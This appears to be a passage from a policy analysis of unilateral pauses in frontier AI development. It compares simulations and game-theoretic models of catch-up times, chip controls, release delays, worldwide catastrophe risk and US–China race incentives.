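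The full model gives the minimum speed the leader needs to stay ahead as a share of its compute. When the two countries are level, neither has anything to copy, so the one that puts more compute into research moves ahead. In Gan's calibration, the leader stays ahead if it uses at least 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, and a quarter of its compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is this low only because Gan's follower has so little compute. If the follower put half its compute into research, the leader would need to use about 3% of its own if the follower had a sixteenth as much compute, and 10% if it had a fifth as much.

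The AI Futures Project's rule reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. That is enough to keep the lead over a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, but not over one with a fifth. The project also assumes that the safety research would incidentally advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research, which would just bring the leader to the 10% it would need.

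In Gan's simulations, the leader's margin becomes small at some point under every pacing rule. Even if the leader races at full speed, the time the follower needs to catch up falls to a minimum of 9.9 months. The minimum is 4.5 months if the leader spends 5% on research and 25% on safety, 3.9 months if a rule limits AI research to older models, and 1.5 months under a monthly ceiling on risk. The last two rules slow the leader most towards the end of the period, when the follower is already highly capable.

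The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models at least nine months old to automate their research. If a foreign rival trailed by six months and had no such rule, its researchers could use better models than the leader's researchers could.

### Chip controls and security

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by reducing the follower's own research, mainly through chip controls, or by reducing diffusion, through better security and measures against distillation. In Gan's simple model, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the lead, while the same cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only nine months, the cut in diffusion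 adds about 0.3 months, so chip controls are more effective.

Even larger cuts add only about one to three months. In the full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Halving diffusion extends it to 14.9. All these figures start from the same gap. If the leader reduced diffusion and then continued at full speed for a while before halting, the gap would widen and the benefit would be larger. Gan leaves out what the measures would cost and whether a government could carry them out.

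In November 2026, the United States began a large test of chip controls with a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, China's compute for training these models would, by the end of 2028, be a little over a month behind where it would otherwise have been.

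Delaying China's compute by six months delays its capabilities by much less than six months. If China's compute would otherwise double every six months, as in Gan's model, the delay halves the compute it has at any given time. China's own research then slows by 29%, which adds about two months to the time it needs to catch up.

The rule's effect is also uncertain. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and the operator of the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the largest Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and middlemen might lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Smaller laboratories have less protection. They make no profit and must keep releasing new models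 to raise money.

There are early reports of delays. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and may not appear until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to work faster than limits on compute, because they affect the refinements between major releases. Limits on compute affect the large training runs behind the next flagship models.

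Reducing diffusion too aggressively can also slow the leader. The AI Futures Project warns that if a government moved researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many of them would quit.

Chip controls may also make the follower more self-reliant. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and that the controls give Beijing more reason to speed up domestic production. A control that reduces China's compute in 2027 could therefore leave it with a stronger chip industry later. But China already wanted its own chips, so the controls may have changed its plans only a little.

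### Delaying releases instead of research

A ChinaTalk article compares two ways the United States could slow down on its own. It could restrict what laboratories use, for example by limiting their compute or the role of AI in AI research. Or it could let them keep building models but make them wait longer before releasing each one, to allow for safety testing. According to the article, restricting inputs would likely lose the United States a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it. Delaying releases would likely preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it.

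Restrictions on inputs shorten a lead less than they seem to, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. By IFP's conversion, a laboratory that gives up half its compute loses 3.25 months of a lead that would be 13 months without diffusion. But it would lose almost 11 months if its research compute were cut tenfold, as in the AI Futures Project's reduction from 50% to 5%.

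The follower would also slow down because it would have less to copy, which would offset some of the lost lead. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the United States to pace AI development alone, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal.

Release delays work differently. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company matches it in October. Now suppose a rule delays the American release until October. If the Chinese company depends entirely on American releases, it matches the model the following April. The American company's public lead, counted from release, is still six months, but its real lead, counted from when it finished the model, grows from nine months to 15. If the Chinese company doesn't need American releases, it matches the model in October as before.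 The American company loses its public lead, but its real lead is still nine months. Actual Chinese companies are somewhere between these two cases, so a delay should leave the real lead the same or larger.

The newsletter essay *America First* similarly argues that American laboratories could agree to slow the public frontier without giving up their lead, because their internal progress need not slow nearly as much. It acknowledges that this is speculation. Delaying releases also does nothing to stop theft, or to stop researchers from talking or changing jobs, all of which spread what a company knows before it releases anything.

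The leader keeps its lead in this scenario because it never stops development. ChinaTalk itself says that withholding models from release isn't pacing. The delay gives the public and safety testers more time, but the company keeps building more capable systems and using them internally. The delay therefore offers little protection to a society worried about what happens inside the laboratories.

### Whether a lost lead can be regained

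Temporarily losing the lead may not matter if the country can regain it. Gan simulates a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but then slows to about 13% of the pace the leader could manage because it has nothing left to copy. The leader restarts with six doublings of extra compute, makes the whole period's progress in under four months, and ends up ahead of the follower.

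This recovery depends on the follower being weak. In Gan's equations, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute finishes within about 30 months, before the leader has restarted. Shorter stops are much safer. After a 12-month halt, the leader finishes at about month 23, well ahead of a follower with a fifth of its compute but less than a month ahead of one with half.

The recovery also depends on the leader buying chips at the usual rate throughout the halt. Companies that cannot train new models might invest less, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. But the AI Futures Project warns that paused companies might stockpile training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. Both would help the leader restart quickly.

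In Gan's model, the strength of the feedback from AI-automated research doesn't affect the catch-up time if the follower relies only on its own research, because the follower gets the same help from AI at each level of capability as the leader did. But feedback makes each month matter more, because progress speeds up as capability grows. At full speed, the first half of the model's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. A follower that passes a halted leader near the end of the period could therefore gain a very large advantage before the leader reacts.

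*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to examine whether such an advantage would last. Two economies compete in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human workers. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital. In the model, better technology leads to wider use. Companies learn from that use how to improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware.

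Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, diffusion and slow investment gradually eliminate the lead. In others, the feedback passes a threshold, and even a modest lead grows until the other economy can no longer compete. AI that rapidly improves itself is enough to cause this outcome, but learning from use or reinvesting profits can also cause it alone.

A stop shuts down the leader's self-improving research, but as long as people go on using existing systems, the leader still learns from that use and earns money to reinvest. Revenue currently favours the United States. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and ChinaTalk argues that income lost by American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Learning from use could favour China, if Astral Codex Ten is right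 that China will be better at putting AI into factories, robots and drones. China might then gain a lasting economic advantage even with slightly worse models than the American ones.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, so the model leaves out the danger that would make a society stop. It is still relevant to how long a country can safely stop. In the model, countermeasures by the economy that is behind work best while the gap is small, and they generally fail once self-improving AI is widening it. A former leader that restarts soon after its rival passes it therefore has a much better chance of recovering than one that waits.

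## What one country's stop does to the risk for everyone

A country that stops can still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival that continues. Gan's model of a leader and a follower calculates the worldwide probability of catastrophe under different policies. It assumes that a leader developing at full speed, with no rival, has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI during the 18 months the model covers. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and nobody has measured the 75%.

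Other estimates are much lower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the median forecast of human extinction at around 5% and uses 15% for a broader set of catastrophes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The percentages below are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting outcomes.

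### Adding up the danger from two countries

Each country in the model has a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

hazard = (danger of holding the current system + danger per step up × speed) × e^(−S).

Holding a system adds danger every month. Moving up to a more capable system adds a further danger that doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Each unit of the country's safety knowledge, S, cuts both dangers to 37% of what they were. A leader that puts the usual 5% of its compute into safety research gains about one unit a year.

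If the hazard over time adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With two countries the totals add, which is the same as multiplying their chances of avoiding a catastrophe. A leader at full speed has a 25% chance of getting through the period safely. A follower six months behind has about an 80% chance of causing no catastrophe before the leader finishes. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%, so the worldwide risk is 80%.

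The follower adds so little because most of the danger comes late. Gan assigns three-quarters of the leader's danger to the second half of the capability scale, which the leader crosses in the last three months. When the leader finishes, the follower still has most of that half ahead of it. The main simulations also assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one finishes. At any given capability level, though, the follower is probably more dangerous than the leader, since it gains safety knowledge half as fast.

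### What the leader does with a pause

If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the worldwide risk falls from 80% to 29%. If it uses the compute to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to 71%.

The gap comes from how much the leader learns. If it puts 55% of its compute into safety research, it learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual and gains 2.2 units of knowledge in the year, which cuts all later danger to 11%. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it still learns at half the usual speed, because in the model half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The half unit it gains cuts later danger only to 60%.

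Some of the safety knowledge gained during the pause only makes up for faster research afterwards. Compute quadruples during the year, so the leader's research then runs twice as fast. By the model's equations, a leader that pauses at the start then covers the whole period in about 11 months instead of 18, and loses the 0.6 units of safety knowledge it would have gained in the other seven. A leader that spent the pause serving customers gained only half a unit, so it finishes with slightly less knowledge than if it had never paused. It is a little safer only because it spends fewer months at each dangerous level. A leader that spent the pause on safety research still has 1.6 extra units.

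A pause that also stops safety research is less useful than one that stops only capability research, but it is easier to enforce. As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, because inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart.

The benefit of safety research is also partly an assumption. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause with an ordinary amount of it lowers a lone leader's risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% as an example of what might be achieved by a different policy, under which outside assessors limit each company's risk. If safety research were half as productive, the year of intensive work would leave about a third of the later danger instead of a ninth.

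Pausing still carries less risk than racing if the starting risk is lower. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a race carries a worldwide risk of 28%. If the hazards are scaled down further, to a starting risk of 15%, the worldwide risk is about 17% for a race and 4% for the pause with safety research. The pause is less effective if the period of development lasts 36 months instead of 18. Racing then carries a risk of 87%, and the best unilateral pause leaves 49%.

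Even the 29% is far from safe. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a developer with a lead of 1 to 12 months to spend on safety, and warns that a lead this short does not ensure a high degree of safety.

A leader can also get much of the benefit without stopping. If it raises safety research to 25% of its compute by taking compute from customers, and continues capability research at full speed, the worldwide risk falls to 57% and the leader keeps its full lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines the same trade for a leader without a rival. Doing more safety research early lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Under a limit on how much customers may lose, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less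 than one additional percentage point.

### Rules that help at home and hurt abroad

Some of the pacing rules proposed for the United States reduce the leader's own risk but increase the risk for the world. The clearest example is a monthly risk ceiling. When a company reaches the ceiling, it slows down just enough to stay below it and moves the spare compute into safety research. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing.

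A risk ceiling has little effect early on, when models are less dangerous, but later it can hold the leader back for a long time. In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan calculates that the final model, without any protection, would be about 57 times as dangerous as a ceiling of roughly 1% a month allows. A company that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17 months to bring the risk down to the ceiling.

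While the leader waits, the follower nearly catches up. It then operates highly capable systems with much less safety knowledge until the leader finishes. In the race, the follower alone had about a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before the leader finished. The published figures imply that the ceiling raises this to around 90%, an increase far larger than the ten-point fall in the leader's own risk.

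Limiting AI research to older models has a similar but weaker effect. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68% and raises the worldwide risk to 87%.

A steady cut in research works much better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the worldwide risk is 41%. The period lasts about 33 months, but much of the delay comes early, when both countries' systems are less dangerous. The leader also builds up safety knowledge from the first month. Cutting capability research further, to 0.85%, the smallest share that keeps the leader ahead, lengthens the period to 47 months and raises the risk to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

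The table gives the main results. The two middle columns show which country's systems cause the catastrophe and may not add up exactly because of rounding. The last column gives results without the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Worldwide risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Worldwide risk if both countries finish |
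|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Full-speed research, 25% to safety | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% to research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% to research, 25% to safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
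| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

Very slow development is much less attractive when a follower is racing. With no rival and safety research at its usual 5% of compute, the best constant share for capability research would be 0.06%, and the risk would be 6%. With a follower racing, the best share is 2.5% and the worldwide risk is 57%. The 41% in the table is lower because the leader there spends five times as much of its compute on safety.

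These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's advice to slow down mainly near the end, when mistakes are most dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. The advice still makes sense if the follower is far behind or also slows down. The project would also let the United States relax its risk limit if China accelerated, while the ceiling in the simulation stays fixed no matter how close the follower gets. A government that watched the follower and adjusted the ceiling could avoid at least some of the harm.

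Slowing the follower also lowers the risk. If diffusion were half as fast, the worldwide risk after a 12-month pause would be 25% instead of 29%, and 18% if the leader used the extra time to pause for longer. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which chip controls might do, would lower the risk to 24% with the longer pause.

### Whether the first to finish ends the danger

All the large reductions in risk depend on the leader's success stopping the follower. Otherwise, the follower goes on to build the same systems with less safety knowledge, and a 12-month pause with safety research leaves a worldwide risk of 94%, compared with 99% if both countries race.

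The harm from the risk ceiling also largely disappears, since the worldwide risk is 99% with or without it. The ceiling raises the risk in the main simulations by delaying the leader's rescue of everyone, so the delay matters little if there is no rescue. The slowest rule in the table, which had looked poor at 67%, becomes the best. With less to copy, the follower also advances more slowly and has more time to learn about safety.

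Gan describes the rescue as an assumption and suggests it might be a "defensive intervention". The winner would have to persuade or force the other country to stop, or give it systems that are safe to use. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed something like this in 2024, arguing that the United States should reach superintelligence first and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack beforehand and that the United States could then intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A nuclear-armed country that had fallen behind in AI might therefore be able to refuse the winner's demand to stop.

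The opposite assumption, that nothing changes when the leader finishes, also seems too strong. A leader with safe superintelligence could offer the follower a great deal in exchange for stopping, and the follower might copy its safety methods. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that anyone building superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, and so calls for global enforcement. If that is right, a leader that finishes safely has removed only the danger from its own project. The 29% is best read as the result of a pause followed by a successful rescue, and the model leaves out the risk that a forcible rescue starts a war.

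### Sharing safety knowledge

If the follower is going to finish anyway, how much it knows about safety matters most. Gan compares three cases in which both countries finish. In the first, the follower learns half as fast as a leader at full speed. In the second, it learns equally fast. In the third, it learns half as fast on its own but also adopts half of what the leader discovers.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns half as fast | Follower learns equally fast | Follower adopts half of the leader's progress |
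|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% to research, 25% to safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

When the leader races, sharing its safety findings lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because it has discovered little. After a pause with safety research, the leader has far more to share, and the risk falls from 94% to 47%. With a steady slowdown that delays the leader by the same 12 months, the risk is lower still, at 35%. So a unilateral stop could protect the world mainly through what the leader learns and shares, even if the follower never slows down.

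Rendall and colleagues think that if one country finds a way to make advanced AI safe and shares it, others would probably adopt it. This is the reverse of the "unilateralist's curse", because one careful country can improve the outcome for everyone. The model's figure of half is still a guess. Methods that work on American AI systems might not work on Chinese ones, and a laboratory in a hurry might ignore any method that slows it down.

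Publishing is the simplest way to share safety research. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish almost all the code and results from their required safety research, mainly so that they gain no advantage from disguising capability work as safety work. Rivals abroad could also read what they publish. But some safety research also makes systems more capable, so publishing it could speed up the follower. If the rules demanded too much openness, companies might protect their secrets by keeping their best models and code out of safety research, which would make the published results less useful.

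### Being overtaken, war and misuse

The catastrophe in these simulations is a loss of control. Rendall and colleagues treat this as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. A unilateral stop affects each of the three differently.

A race makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety work, takes money and staff away from it, and encourages secrecy. When the leading country stops, its laboratories no longer face this pressure. The pressure on a foreign laboratory eases only if it was hurrying because of the leader, and it might hurry more once it sees a chance to get ahead. In Gan's model, the follower doesn't change its pace when the leader stops, because its efforts on capability and safety follow a fixed path. If a real follower slowed down, the worldwide risk would be lower than in the model.

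Stopping plainly makes being overtaken more likely. Racing offers no guarantee either, since at most one country can come first.

The effect on the risk of war is harder to judge. Countries have sometimes attacked a rival because they feared it would soon be too powerful to resist. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would start a war over a technology that still looks theoretical, especially since both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. If the leading country stops before that point, its rival has less reason to attack.

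The danger could return when the follower catches up with the leader. Neither side would then know who was stronger, and each might automate more of its military decisions to avoid falling behind. A sudden restart could be especially alarming, since the leader would resume with a year's extra compute. Announcing when and how development will resume might make the restart less threatening.

Misuse is a separate danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A stop delays the stronger models that such people might use, but doesn't affect models that are already available. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, an American stop would keep the most dangerous models from them only until a Chinese company built and released them.

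## When stopping serves a state's own interest

A country that stops AI development can make the world safer and still end up worse off itself. Whether it ends up worse off depends on what its rival does and on how much worse a catastrophe would be for it than the rival's victory. In the simplest models, each state chooses once between racing and holding back, without seeing the other's choice.

### Trading safety for speed

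*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

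Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both make teams less careful. A large µ makes them more careful, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

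Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for better-informed teams. With µ = 2, the probability of disaster is as follows.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals' capabilities adds danger because teams can use it to work out when they can gain by cutting corners. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. By this logic, published comparisons that put American and Chinese models close together could make both sides less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy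 can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

Adding rivals can lower the risk. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only the weaker ones cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. When e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model is less useful for judging a decision to stop, because in it a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success. A team therefore has no reason to give up the race to avoid a disaster.

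### RAND's two kinds of race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries. Each develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. One country will build it first and receive a payoff of A, and the other will receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

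When the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of being first, multiplied by what being first is worth. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the left side is 2. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both stay at the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If c is 3, a country gets only 5 by accelerating alone, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

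Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that are built on a shared understanding of the risks. This follows partly from their assumption that if one country accelerates, both face the full danger, c, whatever the other does. A country that holds back alone therefore loses ground and gains no safety, however large c is.

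As the simulations in the previous section showed, a second racing country can add to the danger. Suppose the cost in the example is 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 3 by holding back and 2 by accelerating, so it should hold back. If the rival holds back, the country gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back, so it should accelerate. Each country does best by doing the opposite of the other, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, a second racer adds nothing to the danger.

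Their cautious option is also milder than a stop, since a country at the baseline pace still has a chance of being first. If a country that stopped had no such chance, x would be 0, and in the example c would have to be above 4, rather than 2, for accelerating alone to leave a country worse off.

### When a catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, models a race in which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. A leader and a follower each decide whether to race or pause, and the first to build superintelligence wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W = 1 and as much as the winner if W = 0.

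In a catastrophe, both states get a payoff of −C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with a missile or a cyberweapon, which mainly harms the enemy.

A winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, and a winner that raced causes one with a probability of 15%. In return, racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability relative to a rival that pauses. Who wins then depends on the capability gap and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence:

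leader's chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function. A smaller σ makes it more certain that the more capable state wins. With σ = 0.1, the leader's chance is 50% at a gap of 0, 82% at 0.15 and 95% at 0.3.

The next table applies the model to two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Choices | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 2 | Payoff if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
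| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, part of a wider class called "Preemption" in which both states race. At C = 2 it is a stag hunt, which the paper calls "Trust". At C = 10 each state pauses whatever the other does, a situation called "Safe Harmony".

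Pausing alone serves a state's interest only at such a high C because it reduces the risk of catastrophe so little. If both states race, the risk is 15% and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one pauses, its chance of winning drops to 18%, but the risk drops only to 12.3%, because the state still racing will probably win.

The exact switching points come from two formulas. Write r for the 15% risk and q for the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state pauses if its rival also pauses when

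C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ (W(1 − r)/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

| State | W | σ | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Either of two equal states | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Either of two equal states | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a gap of 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | any | any |
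| Follower with a gap of 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's prize is smaller or uncertainty is greater. If σ doubles, the extra speed from racing changes the odds less, and the C needed to make pausing alone worthwhile falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

A gap of 0.3 is twice what a state gains by racing, so the leader stays ahead even if it pauses and the follower races. At C = 2 the leader pauses, because its chance of winning is still 82% and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 2.7%. The follower races, because that raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. This is the fourth situation, "Subversion". If C is above 3.9, the follower pauses too. The follower's other threshold, 17.8, has no effect at this gap because the leader never races.

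This result holds only when the leader has a very large lead. If the follower would win an even race 25% of the time instead of 5%, it still races at C = 2 whatever the leader does, but the leader now races in response. The leader pauses alone at C = 2 only if the follower's chance of winning an even race is below about 15%.

### A pause that can still win

In this model, a pausing state takes every precaution but can still be the first to build superintelligence, which is closer to pacing than to a halt. A leader that truly halts while a rival continues will eventually lose the race. If we assume it always loses, its payoff with W = 1 is −0.15C. Racing would carry the same 15% risk but give it some chance of winning, so racing would be better at any C.

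Abraham and colleagues' model leads to the same result for the same reason. If the danger is just as great when the rival races alone, a country that stops gives up its position without becoming any safer. A unilateral halt can serve a state's own interest only if it lowers the worldwide risk, as the 12-month pause did in Gan's simulations.

The joint pause in the model also has unrealistically few drawbacks. One of the two states still builds superintelligence, without any danger, and neither loses anything by waiting. Adding a loss from delay would raise the C needed for a joint stop.

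### A dilemma or a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the AI race is a "trust dilemma", its name for a stag hunt. It is responding to people who favour racing, who usually argue that a country must race because its rival will. The paper accepts two of their assumptions, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their survival. It derives three dangers from these assumptions.

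The first danger is war, because rivals might attack the project before it succeeded. The project could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand its importance, did not know how advanced it was, or expected to win themselves. If they can steal its results, they have less reason to attack, but then the project gains no lead. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

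The second danger is losing control of the system. An advantage can be decisive only if capability jumps faster than rivals can react, and such a jump leaves little time to learn how to control the system. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would also gain power over their own country, so winning the race could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country's payoff is 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that an agreement could last even if verification were far from perfect.

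The payoffs strongly affect how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it is worth pausing itself. For equal states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state must be 79% sure at C = 2 but only 20% sure at C = 5. Even if the race is a problem of trust, states may not be able to trust each other enough to pause.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how much a country would gain by winning the race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They list five kinds of catastrophe, from a takeover by misaligned AI to a preventive war, and argue that technical work on controlling AI would prevent only the takeover. They therefore lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

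They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country might need to be far ahead to dominate others, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. If the payoff for racing alone were slightly below 3, the game would be a stag hunt.

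Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, so their case against racing is not yet a case for stopping alone. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would further lower the payoff for a mutual race and could make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival. Leonard Dung is an author of both *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and the paper with Rendall.

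Much of the disagreement comes down to one ratio. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, victory is worth 1, defeat 1 − W and catastrophe −C. Compared with victory, a state loses W in a defeat and 1 + C in a catastrophe, and the thresholds depend only on

(1 + C)/W,

which is how many times worse a catastrophe is than a defeat. With σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk, two equal states have a prisoner's dilemma if the ratio is below 2.6, a problem of trust if it is between 2.6 and 9.9, and a reason to pause alone if it is higher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the ratio by lowering W, and writers who stress extinction raise it by increasing C.

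A government that considers subjugation by a rival as bad as annihilation has a ratio of 1 and should race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers a Chinese success as bad as extinction, it goes ahead. But suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of defeat, while going ahead carries a 10% chance of extinction. Holding back is better if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat.

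The risk matters as much as the ratio. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a joint pause is stable if

r × (1 + C) ≥ 0.39,

provided the speed gained by racing stays the same. If r is 39% or more, a joint pause is stable even when a catastrophe is no worse than defeat. This supports Katzke and Futerman's central point. Anyone who expects a sudden jump to decisive military power should also expect a high risk of losing control, and can't assume a high W and a low r at the same time.

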